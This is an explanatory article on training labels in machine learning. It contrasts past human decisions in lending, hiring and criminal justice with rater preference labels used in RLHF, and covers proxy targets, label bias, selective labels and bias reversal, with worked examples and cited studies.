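# Past Human Decisions and Rater Preferences as Training Labels

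## Labels, targets and the two kinds compared

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict for an example. A bank that wants a model to sort loan applications starts from its old files, each of which pairs facts about an applicant (income, debts, the sum requested) with a label such as "approved". A training program has the model predict each label, measures the error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. After many passes through the files, the model can predict the label for a new one. Engineers call this supervised learning.

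The training procedure doesn't test the labels. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject those graduates too.

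Human judgment supplies two quite different kinds of training labels. One is the record of past decisions and their results, which developers use to train models for lending, hiring and criminal justice. The other is the choices people make between answers from a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots.

### The label and the target

The target is what a model's designers want predicted or achieved, whether or not anyone recorded it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y for the recorded label and Y* for the unobserved target. A lender cares about creditworthiness but has records of loan default, a court cares about reoffending but has records of re-arrest, and an employer cares about job performance but has supervisors' reviews. In each case Y is a proxy label, a recorded label that stands in for a target nobody recorded, or could record.

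*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates two reasons for the gap. Some targets cannot be observed, such as a person's true criminal behaviour, while others could be measured but practical barriers get in the way. For example, a health system could assess every patient's needs in detail, but it usually has only the bills. One widely used American algorithm predicted costs to find patients who would benefit from extra care. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) recount that Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm in 2019 and found that Black patients often cost considerably less than white patients with similar needs. As a result, the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

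Choosing the target, Y, is only partly a technical decision. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites fieldwork by Passi and Barocas, who watched data scientists turn organisations' goals into prediction problems and found that this involved judgment and negotiation. Barocas and Selbst make the same point about hiring, arguing that there are many ways to define a "good" employee and that reasonable people will disagree about them.

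Y can also differ from Y* even when nobody has substituted another quantity for the target. A pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip, is designed to measure blood oxygen, the quantity doctors want. But Li and colleagues cite a finding that it missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. A model trained on those readings would have poor labels even though its target is right.

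### A loan file and a pair of answers

When a bank marks a mortgage application "approved", a loan officer has judged it to decide whether to lend. The bank could lose money on a bad loan, and the applicant could lose a house. The record of this decision contains little detail. US mortgage lenders report their applications under rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* allows only a handful of entries for the action taken, each with a date: the lender made the loan, approved it but the applicant did not take it up, denied it, or closed the file as incomplete, or the applicant withdrew.

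"Denied" covers different kinds of cases. Suppose the bank refuses one applicant outright. It offers a second a smaller loan than she requested, and she declines it. It approves a third on condition that he meets a debt-to-income limit, and he doesn't. The rules count all three as denials, so a model that learns from this register gets the same label for each. The label records what the institution did, not whether the officer thought the applicant would repay.

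A preference label records which of two model answers to the same request a rater chose. A rater is a person, usually paid, who compares or scores model answers. Companies publish little about this work, so InstructGPT, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT, is still a useful example because OpenAI released some of its instructions to raters. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For each request, a contractor scored the answers from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking yields one preference label, so ranking four answers yields six labels and ranking nine yields 36.

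The contractor was paid to follow somebody else's instructions, and had to infer what the person who typed the request wanted without seeing where the answer would end up. The contractor also had little at stake in any one choice, since they were not going to send the email or follow the advice. The label drops much of what the rater thought. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, describes forms that ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers have often reduced the reply to a binary choice before training. "Chosen" therefore means better than the alternative on the screen, though both answers may be wrong.

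Preference labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages in Ouyang and colleagues' version. First, contractors write good answers, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them. Second, the developer collects comparisons and trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. This training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which links choices to scores. Third, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers without further human labelling, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 requests respectively.

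A lender can read a predicted "approved" directly, as advice on one applicant. In RLHF, the predicted preference is instead the target for training a second model. This worked very well by the raters' own standard, since contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Contractors who had supplied none of the training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

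### Decisions and outcomes

A decision label records what a person or institution decided, such as a bank's approval of a loan. An outcome label records what happened after the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The same loan file can have both, though the outcome may not be known until a few years later. A model trained on decision labels learns to predict whether the bank would approve an applicant, while a model trained on outcome labels learns to predict whether the applicant would repay.

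The outcome is usually closer to what the lender wants. But it exists only for people the bank approved, a problem called selective labels. It may also still be a proxy, since a sound borrower can default because a factory closed. Some outcome labels are also judgments. A supervisor's review comes after the hiring decision but is still one person's opinion of another, and promotions and pay rises, as Li and colleagues note, are also managers' decisions.

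Guerdan and colleagues describe the Oracle Test, a useful thought experiment from earlier work on child-welfare screening. One imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what worries would remain. If the label is the bank's decision, the model reproduces the bank's decisions, including its favouritism. If the label is re-arrest, the model predicts every arrest, including those that result more from heavy policing than from crime. If the label is a rater's preference, the model predicts every choice the rater would make, and researchers disagree about whether any worries would remain.

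### By-products and labels made to order

Institutions produce decision labels as a by-product of other work, and developers use them afterwards. Li and colleagues observe that models often train on data that organisations stored for other purposes. American insurance claims, for instance, are recorded in careful detail because money depends on them, and developers reuse them for many kinds of medical prediction. A developer using past loan decisions cannot ask the loan officer a different question, and cannot always recover what the officer knew. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a social worker who considers things heard on a phone call when deciding whether to recommend an investigation, while the model has only the administrative record.

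Preference labels are made to order for a developer. In Lambert's account, the buyer and vendor sign a contract and agree on long instructions covering priorities and awkward cases, and the vendor then delivers the labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. The buyer can expect to discard part of the early batches while the two sides clarify what they mean.

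The developer's own aims shape those instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company said it intended the document as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes it as a target for model behaviour and adds that no single method teaches all of it. OpenAI has thus written down a good part of Y* separately from any label.

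Instructions affect which answers raters choose. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed these instructions carefully could compare the same two answers and prefer one in training and the other in evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues also told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. They did not test this, and they called for more study of how instructions change the labels.

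Some preference data doesn't fit this contrast in origin. Chatbot companies also ask ordinary users to pick between two answers mid-conversation, and those choices are closer to by-products. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without a rater. AI systems also now supply many comparisons, though Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

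### Random and systematic error

Both kinds of label contain errors, and collecting more labels reduces only some of them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement, equal to the true value plus an error, and divides the error by source. Some error comes from the item, since an ambiguous claim can mislead every annotator. Some comes from the annotator, as when a person without medical knowledge misjudges the same health claim every time. The rest comes from the occasion, as when a tired or distracted person labels the same item differently on different days.

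Random errors tend to cancel when scores are averaged. Suppose an answer deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale (Y* = 5), and each rater's score misses by about one point, as often high as low. The average of n independent scores then misses by about 1/√n points. If the raters also all prefer long answers, and this adds half a point to their scores for this one, each score is Y = Y* + 0.5 + random error.

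| Scores averaged | Average with random error only | Average with a shared lean of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 ± 0.5 | 5.5 ± 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 ± 0.1 | 5.5 ± 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 ± 0.01 | 5.5 ± 0.01 |

The half point is a systematic error, which shifts scores in one direction and so does not average out. With only four scores, it is hard to distinguish from noise. Averaging 10,000 scores removes nearly all the noise but still leaves the result about half a point off.

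Even random errors in yes-or-no labels can shift the recorded rate, and more data will not correct the shift. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in a group are creditworthy, and a careless clerk flips one entry in ten at random. The record will show 74 as creditworthy (72 of the 80, plus 2 of the other 20). This error is fairly mild, because the rate stays well above half and anyone who knows the clerk's error rate can work back to 80. Now suppose the clerk is careful, but the bank rejects half of the group's creditworthy applicants and everyone who is not creditworthy. The record will show 40 approvals per 100, and more files from the same bank will only make that figure more certain. A model that cannot tell the group's members apart, and that approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above half, will reject them all.

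Li and colleagues tested this with US census records from 1994, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned more than $50,000. They considered a developer who treats income as a proxy for something like the pay that people's skills deserve. They created an artificial Y* to check against by relabelling enough women as high earners to match the men's rate. They then trained a model on ten labels and added more one at a time, using an algorithm that took fairness between the sexes into account when choosing whom to label next. As labels were added, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the artificial target.

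A second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had marked as offensive or not. Li and colleagues took an earlier majority vote as the target and trained on labels from whichever worker was most biased against posts in African American English. The pattern was the same as in the census experiment. They deliberately built a worst case here and simulated the target there, so the results show that extra labels can make things worse, but not how often they do.

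In both experiments, a developer with only the recorded labels would have seen bias fall. Li and colleagues define label bias as a mismatch between Y and Y* that varies by group. They point out that nobody can detect it from data alone, because it depends on what someone wanted the label to measure.

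## What past decisions record in lending, hiring and criminal justice

Label bias depends on what someone wanted the label to measure, so a developer has to look beyond the data file to how the institution made the record. Banks, employers and courts each make several records about a person over time. A developer can train a model on any of these records, and each kind has its own errors.

### The wrong quantity and the biased recorder

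Li and colleagues sort label bias into types, two of which matter most for past decisions. A construct gap arises when the label is defined as something other than the target. A university that wants students who will succeed may train a model on grade averages, because no single number captures success. Human labelling bias arises when people supply the labels and systematically mark down one group, which can happen even when they are asked about the target itself. Li and colleagues cite a finding that people who scored as more sexist on a psychological test were less likely to notice gender bias in image search results.

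A construct gap is any error that would remain if a perfectly fair person made the record, and the remedy is a different label. If the record measures exactly the right thing but an ordinary person makes it, any tendency to judge one group more harshly is human labelling bias. The remedy is then a different judge, better instructions or a statistical correction. Many records have both faults. For example, pay is not the same thing as skill, and the managers who set it may also favour men.

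Li and colleagues give a formula for label bias. With Y for the label, Y* for the target and G for a person's group, a label is biased if, for some group g,

P(Y = Y* | G = g) ≠ P(Y = Y* | G ≠ g).

Under this formula, a label is biased if it matches the target more often for one group than for everyone else. This is slightly narrower than the idea behind it, because it ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose a bank wrongly approves 10 of every 100 applicants in one group and wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 in another. The label matches the target 90% of the time in both groups, so the formula detects no bias, although the bank plainly favours the first group. A developer also needs to know whether the errors help or hurt each group.

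Guerdan and colleagues add a diagram of causes. The facts in the file (X) and whatever else the decision-maker knew (Z) influence the decision (D). In lending, hiring and criminal justice, the decision then influences both the outcome label and the target. A loan changes a borrower's finances, and a night in jail can cost a defendant a job. Guerdan and colleagues list four problems that follow, on top of ordinary measurement error:

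- The decision changes the outcome it was meant to anticipate (an intervention effect).
- Outcomes are missing for people whom the institution turned away (selective labels).
- Past decisions let in more of some groups than others, so the outcome data cover those groups better (selection bias).
- Something in Z, such as a remark in an interview, influenced both the decision and the outcome (confounding).

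A developer who trains on decision labels avoids most of these problems, but only by giving up on the outcome.

### Lending: approval, then default

An approval is a lender's judgment that a loan is worth making. Even a fair lender refuses some reliable borrowers, for instance because the house is worth less than the loan, so approval is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness. This difference is called a construct gap. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from one group also adds human labelling bias to the labels.

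Default is closer to what the lender cares about, but the lender still has to define it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes the example of a bank that cannot measure creditworthiness directly and uses nonpayment after six months instead. If the bank checks only those six months, a borrower who stops paying in the seventh counts as a good borrower.

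The officer's prejudice can also get into the default label through the terms of the loan. Suppose an officer charges one of two equally reliable borrowers a higher rate. The higher payments make that borrower more likely to default, and a model trained on defaults then learns that similar borrowers are risky. Some evidence of unequal terms comes from a study of US mortgage data from 2000, cited in *AI and Housing Discrimination* (Zou and Khern-am-nuai, 2022). It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were twice as likely as white borrowers to receive subprime loans, which cost more, even if they qualified for ordinary ones.

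### How a cut-off widens a gap

A model can also amplify the bias in its labels. Suppose groups A and B are equally creditworthy, and lenders approved 60% of A and 45% of B. A model whose only input is each applicant's group learns to predict those two rates. If a bank then approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%, it approves everyone in A and no one in B, which widens the gap in approval rates from 15 percentage points to 100.

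The model's two probabilities are correct, but turning them into decisions can widen the gap between the groups. If the groups are the same size, approving everyone in A and no one in B matches the lenders' decisions 57.5% of the time. Approving 60% of A and 45% of B at random would keep the gap at 15 points, but would match the lenders' decisions only about 51% of the time. A developer who chooses the more accurate rule will therefore widen the gap.

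More information about the applicants lessens this. Suppose each file also shows whether the applicant's finances are strong, middling or weak. A third of each group is in each class, and the lenders approved B 15 percentage points less often in every class.

| Finances | Lenders approved in A | Lenders approved in B | Model with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 80% | Approves everyone |
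| Middling | 55% | 40% | Approves A, rejects B |
| Weak | 30% | 15% | Rejects everyone |
| All applicants | 60% | 45% | Approves 67% of A and 33% of B |

The gap is now 33 points, and it falls entirely on applicants with middling finances. How much a cut-off widens a gap depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. If every file were clearly strong or clearly weak, a 15-point penalty would not push anyone across it, so the gap would disappear and the model would be fairer than the lenders who supplied its labels.

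Zou and Khern-am-nuai looked for this kind of widening in 2,861,627 US mortgage applications from 2019, comparing Black applicants with everyone else, including people who did not give their race. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the facts in a file into a probability, to predict whether the lender had approved each application. They did this on 100 random samples of 10,000 applications and averaged the results.

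Lenders had approved 18.1% of the Black applicants and 39.6% of the others. The model approved 11.1% and 33.7%. The Black approval rate fell from 46% to 33% of the other applicants' rate, and Zou and Khern-am-nuai concluded from this ratio that the model amplified the bias. The gap in percentage points barely changed, from 21.5 to 22.6. In another of their tests, on 572,326 applications, the gap narrowed from 21.7 to 17.4 points, although the ratio also fell, from 45% to 38%. The model approved a smaller share of both groups, and Black applicants, who started from a lower rate, lost a larger share of their approvals.

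This fits the cut-off example. In the larger test, lenders had approved 38.0% of applicants and the model approved 26.8%. The model rejected 68,642 people whom lenders had approved and approved 4,551 whom lenders had rejected. The published counts and accuracy rates imply that it rejected about 41% of the Black applicants whom lenders had approved, compared with about 31% of the other applicants whom lenders had approved. Apparently a larger share of the approved Black applicants had files that resembled those of rejected applicants.

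It is less clear how much of the lenders' own gap was bias. Using one of their methods for comparing similar applicants, Zou and Khern-am-nuai estimated the effect of race at about 4 percentage points, far below the raw gap. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the seven numerical variables in their data describe the loan, the property and the neighbourhood, and do not include a credit score. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential application files, which are a better basis for measuring bias.

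Zou and Khern-am-nuai also trained a version of the model that had to approve both groups at nearly the same rate. The gap in approval rates fell to 1.5 points, but the number of applicants the model approved and the lender had rejected rose from 4,551 to 21,039. They described the extra approvals as a cost to lenders. However, the data don't include repayments, so an "error" here is only a disagreement with a past lender, and nobody knows how many of the 21,039 would have repaid. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai later wrote that lenders should worry less about such errors if the labels are skewed by race.

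### Hiring: interview, then offer, then job performance

Hiring data can contain errors that arise before a recruiter makes any decision. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction*, note that people who expect to be stereotyped may not apply, or may do worse on a selection test because of the pressure. Applicants' files can therefore understate their ability.

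The recruiter then chooses whom to interview, usually from a CV. French employers use CVs in 88% of recruitments and tests of knowledge or intelligence in 28%, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite. An interview label therefore mostly records what a recruiter thought of a CV. An offer is based on more evidence about the candidate, but it also depends on who else applied. The same person could win a job in March and lose an identical one in June to a stronger applicant, so an offer is a poor measure of ability even when the panel is fair. Li and colleagues add that panel members may disagree about whether a candidate is qualified because they value different things.

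In hiring, job performance comes closest to the target, but the label is often a supervisor's review. The later label in lending is a payment record rather than the loan officer's opinion, whereas in hiring it usually replaces the recruiter's opinion with a manager's. Training on the later label narrows the construct gap but may leave the human labelling bias unchanged.

Amazon developed and then abandoned a CV screener that favoured men for technical jobs, which Wang and colleagues cite as a documented case of discrimination. Developers often build the training data for such tools by comparing applicants with the people a company hired. Women can then score badly because recruiters turned them down or because few women applied. The screener's preference for men does not show which of these happened at Amazon, and fairer recruiters would fix only the first problem.

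Real employers rarely know who the best candidate was, so Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 recruitments with five candidates each. Every candidate had five scores for ability, five for traits that attract discrimination, and five for other facts that correlate with those traits. In a fair recruitment, the candidate with the highest average ability got the job. Wang and colleagues then added bias to the records in two ways. In one, the recruiter excluded candidates with disfavored traits and chose among the rest by ability. In the other, the recruiter chose by measured ability, but stereotype pressure had lowered some candidates' scores.

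Wang and colleagues trained five common algorithms on the record of who got each job and tested them on 500 new recruitments. Trained on fair records, the algorithms could pick the best candidate about 97% of the time. Trained on biased records, they did so only about 55% of the time in the worst cases, while a random choice among five candidates would succeed 20% of the time. More complicated algorithms did no better than logistic regression, although the researchers had not fully tuned them.

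They also tried removing the discriminated traits from the files, as employers do when they remove names and photographs. This helped a good deal when the remaining facts correlated only weakly with the traits (a correlation of 0.2). At a correlation of 0.8 it made almost no difference, because the model recovered the traits from those facts. Wang and colleagues point out that single correlations as high as 0.8 are very rare. But several weakly correlated facts can together reveal a trait. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, which can reveal their gender even if no single page does.

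### Criminal justice: arrest, then charge, then conviction

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit a crime. Police record arrests, prosecutors record charges and courts record convictions, but no office records crimes themselves.

Arrest records omit crimes that the police never hear of or never solve, and they include some innocent people. These errors matter more because they are uneven, depending partly on where the police are. Showing this requires a measure of offending that does not come from police files, such as surveys of drug use. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black Americans make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes two further studies. One used surveys and direct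 observation in Seattle to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. The other estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the chance of a ticket for the same speeding varied by neighbourhood.

Bias in arrests is harder to check for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that police arrest Black Americans for violent crimes at a much higher rate than white Americans, while courts convict them at a lower rate, and they take this as a sign of bias in arrests. This is weaker evidence than the drug surveys, since a case can fail for reasons unrelated to the arrest, such as a witness refusing to testify. They acknowledge that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes.

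Using charges or convictions as labels instead of arrests filters out some mistaken arrests, because prosecutors drop weak cases and courts demand more proof. It also filters out some guilty people, so the labels contain fewer false accusations but miss more offences. Each step also adds another person's judgment. Racial bias may not shrink either, since Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite evidence of bias in convictions too, and a conviction always starts from an arrest.

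Even if police were perfectly fair, there would still be a gap between what reoffending labels record and what they are meant to measure. COMPAS is a commercial risk score used in American courts, and its makers define reoffending as any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016, it counted arrests that were serious enough for fingerprinting and led to a charge. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that parole and bail decisions should instead depend on the risk of violent crime, which neither definition isolates. Under either one, someone arrested for a minor theft can get the same label as someone who attacks a stranger.

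Researchers can add errors of their own. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a later review which found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit only to people with no new arrest. ProPublica's data therefore included too many reoffenders, and many academic studies have used that data.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. The label they describe is the COMPAS score itself, with 6 to 10 counting as high risk. Black defendants were about 2.1 times as likely as others to be high-risk in the data and about 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. This is another example of a model widening a gap in its labels, but it does not measure the bias in arrests because the label is not a new arrest.

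### What changing the label did

In criminal justice, nobody can test a model trained on arrests against actual crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues could better test the health-care algorithm they examined in 2019, because their data included both the proxy (the cost of each patient's care) and more direct measures of illness. The fault was almost entirely a construct gap between cost and illness. Care for Black patients cost less than care for equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to it. The bills were correct, and the gap could arise without any doctor or clerk misjudging a patient.

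Zanger-Tishler and colleagues report that Obermeyer and colleagues improved both accuracy and fairness by training on a more direct measure of medical need instead of cost, without needing fairer record-keepers or more patients.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tested how much a developer could improve the results without changing the label. Using an artificial copy of the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect privacy, they trained two models to predict the next year's costs. One used 150 predictors, including age, sex, race and past spending. The other used only the 128 that described current health. They compared how well the models found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of them, however many places the care programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps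 predict future spending, but it also reflects unequal access to care.

A count of chronic diseases is still a proxy for illness, since a patient must see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Ceccon and colleagues note that poor care leads to underdiagnosis in medical data. The new label probably still misses some illness among people with little access to care, though less than the old one did.

### Why an extra predictor can make a model worse

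Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding predictors can make a model worse at predicting the target, and their main example is re-arrest. Developers usually assume that extra predictors do no harm because training will ignore the useless ones, which is roughly true for predicting the label.

Suppose two people were each arrested twice for theft last year. Police catch one theft in five in the first person's district and one in ten in the second's, so the same record suggests about 10 thefts by the first person and about 20 by the second. Suppose also that the average offender in either district commits 12 thefts a year, and that people's yearly thefts tend to move halfway back towards that average.

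| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Thefts last year | 10 | 20 |
| Expected thefts next year | 11 | 16 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.2 | 1.6 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the district improves its arrest predictions, because it correctly predicts more arrests for the person in the heavily policed district, but it makes the model worse at predicting thefts. A judge who treats this score as the risk of crime will then detain the person who is likely to steal less.

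Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let X be the predictors already in the model and Z the one under consideration. The larger model's prediction is f(X, Z) = E[Y | X, Z], and the smaller model's is f(X) = E[Y | X]. If

Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X) ≤ 0,

then the smaller model's average squared error on the target is no larger than the larger model's. In words, take people who are alike on X. If those with higher scores from the larger model do not tend to have more of the target, Z is not helping. For a model that is linear in Z, the rule is simpler. A developer should leave out a predictor that, among otherwise similar people, rises with the label but falls with the target, or the reverse. In the example, heavier policing goes with more arrests but fewer thefts.

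The result depends on systematic error in the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra predictors generally help if the label equals the target plus random noise unrelated to the predictors.

A developer can calculate how a predictor relates to the label, but usually has to guess how it relates to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that this guess can change which model performs better, using data on 25,918 people whom police in a large US county had arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict re-arrest from age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had no record of actual offending and could not tell from arrest data alone how it varied by district, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. They measured how often each model ranked a simulated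 reoffender above someone who did not reoffend. The smaller model did better if people in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the larger one did better if they were sufficiently more likely to.

### Why more examples can go to the wrong group

Collecting more examples has a similar problem. In the census experiment by Li and colleagues, evaluating the model against the recorded labels hid the growing bias and made the wrong group appear disadvantaged. The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against those labels, but less accurate for women when measured against the target. A likely reason is that about nine in ten women in the data were low earners, so a model that predicted low earnings for almost every woman would usually match the recorded labels.

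The mortgage model's accuracy was misleading in the same way. The model matched lenders' decisions for 92.6% of Black applicants and 86.8% of others, but a rule that rejected every Black applicant would have matched 82% of the decisions about them.

Biased labels can misdirect methods that choose which examples to label next by finding the group with the lowest measured accuracy. In the census data, such a method would select more men. Li and colleagues found the same reversal with Twitter posts. The model was more accurate on posts in African American English than on other posts when measured against the biased workers' labels, but less accurate on them when measured against the target labels. A developer relying on the biased labels would have collected more of the other posts.

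Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of label bias with those of having too few examples from a disadvantaged group. They used seven data sets, five containing tables of facts about people or places and two containing medical images. In the training data, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how easily group membership could be predicted from the other data. They left the test data unchanged. Missing examples did less harm than researchers commonly assume, but biased labels could do far more when group membership was easy to predict.

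This suggests that an employer with a biased hiring record should correct the labels before looking for more CVs from women. However, Ceccon and colleagues treated each data set's original labels as correct when they tested the models. The experiment therefore shows the harm from bias they added, not from any bias already in the data, such as in the arrests recorded in COMPAS.

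## People and answers for which no label exists

A bank has no default label for an applicant it refused, because someone who never receives a loan cannot default on it. Similarly, a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, and a firm never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A model trained on such selective labels must still score everyone.

### How a decision hides an outcome

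Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and a bank approves 300. Two years later, 285 of them have repaid and 15 have defaulted, a default rate of 5%. The bank's records don't show how many of the 700 refused applicants would have defaulted. If half of them would have, the rate among all applicants would have been 36.5%, but if only a tenth would have, it would have been 8.5%.

How much this matters depends on why the bank refused people. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, use a standard distinction from statistics. Let X be the facts in the file, Y the outcome and A the bank's approval. Outcomes are "missing at random" if

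P(A | X, Y) = P(A | X),

which means that once the facts in the file are known, approval has no further connection with repayment. This holds if a formula makes every decision from the file. Refused and approved applicants with the same file then default at the same rate, and the bank can learn about one from the other. It fails if a loan officer overrules the formula because of, say, a court judgment for debt that the file doesn't show. The approved applicants are then safer than refused ones whose files look the same. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a lender can rarely tell which case it is in, because the unrecorded reasons are by definition not in its data.

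Even when outcomes are missing at random, the bank needs some approved applicants of every kind. Statisticians write this condition as P(A = 1 | x) > 0 for every file x. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that it is rarely reasonable to assume this here. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, nobody of that kind appears among the labelled cases.

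### When a higher bar reverses the bias

Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on a biased manager's records can have the opposite bias to the manager's.

In a hypothetical example, applicants from groups A and B have identical CVs. A manager interviews them all and forms a fairly accurate impression of each, but nobody records it. A quarter of each group has an 80% chance of doing well in the job, a quarter 60%, a quarter 40% and a quarter 20%. The manager hires applicants from A if their chance is at least 50%, but applicants from B only if it is at least 70%. A developer who has the CVs and each applicant's group, but not the manager's impressions, could train three different models.

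| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of doing well, all applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants hired | 50% | 25% |
| Model of success, trained only on people hired | 70% | 80% |
| Model of the manager's decision | 50% | 25% |
| Model of success, with everyone else counted as a failure | 35% | 20% |

The model trained only on people the manager hired gives group B higher predictions than group A. The manager hired members of B only if they were better, and the model attributes their success to their group and CVs because it has no data from the interviews. If the manager had held B to the same 50% bar as A, the model would have predicted 70% for both groups, so the manager's bias against B raised the model's prediction for B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. By contrast, a model that predicts the manager's decision reproduces the bias against B.

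Even with bias reversal, the model overestimates both groups, and its error for B grows as the manager becomes more biased against B. More bias makes the model more favourable to B, but the model may still rate B below A for other reasons. Conversely, if a manager sets a lower bar for a group to help it, a model trained on the people hired will tend to rate that group lower.

The proof requires that outcomes exist only for people the decision-maker selected, and that the decision-maker knows something useful that the developer's data lack. It also requires that the decision-maker consistently apply a different bar to one group, whether out of dislike, cost or misperception. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is measured fairly, which is doubtful in practice because arrest records and supervisors' reviews contain errors. They show that random noise in the decision-maker's judgment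 need not change the result, but they warn that stereotypes, or poorer judgment about one group, might. If the developer removes race from the data, the effect may disappear or change direction, depending on how well the remaining data predict race.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with police records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which included more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. In this setting, a biased officer searches more people from the disfavoured group, so the searches of that group include more people with little sign of guilt. Rambachan and Roth discarded some of the searches to imitate different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians, and did not give the models the officers' stated reasons for the stops. As the imitated bias grew, a model trained on the outcomes of searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model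 trained to predict the searches themselves placed more of them there. Because the bias was artificial, the exercise shows that the mechanism can operate on realistic data, but not that it operated in New York.

### Counting the unselected as failures

The last row of the table describes a common shortcut, in which a developer who wants to use every file records missing outcomes as "failure". The label then becomes the outcome multiplied by the decision (Y × A), which is 1 only for people who were both selected and successful. Bias against a group in the decisions directly lowers that group's labels, and the model learns that bias.

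Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, report that this shortcut and predicting the recruiter's decision are both common in CV-screening software. Medical researchers do something similar when they record patients without a test result as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on such records underestimates women's risk. If doctors use it to decide whom to test, they will test fewer women, and the next set of records will contain even fewer diagnoses of heart disease in women.

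Dropping the untested patients avoids this error, but Chang and Wiens point out that it leaves little data on the kinds of patients doctors rarely test. Their method trains a model on tested patients, uses its predictions as provisional labels for the others, and retrains it with an adjustment for how likely each patient was to be tested. This reduced bias in their simulations, but neither approach can provide information about patients who had no chance of being tested.

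### An algorithm that looks for unfamiliar applicants

A firm can also create some of the missing labels by interviewing people it would normally reject. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied what effect this might have at a large American company, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of the applications based on the CV and other information submitted online, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

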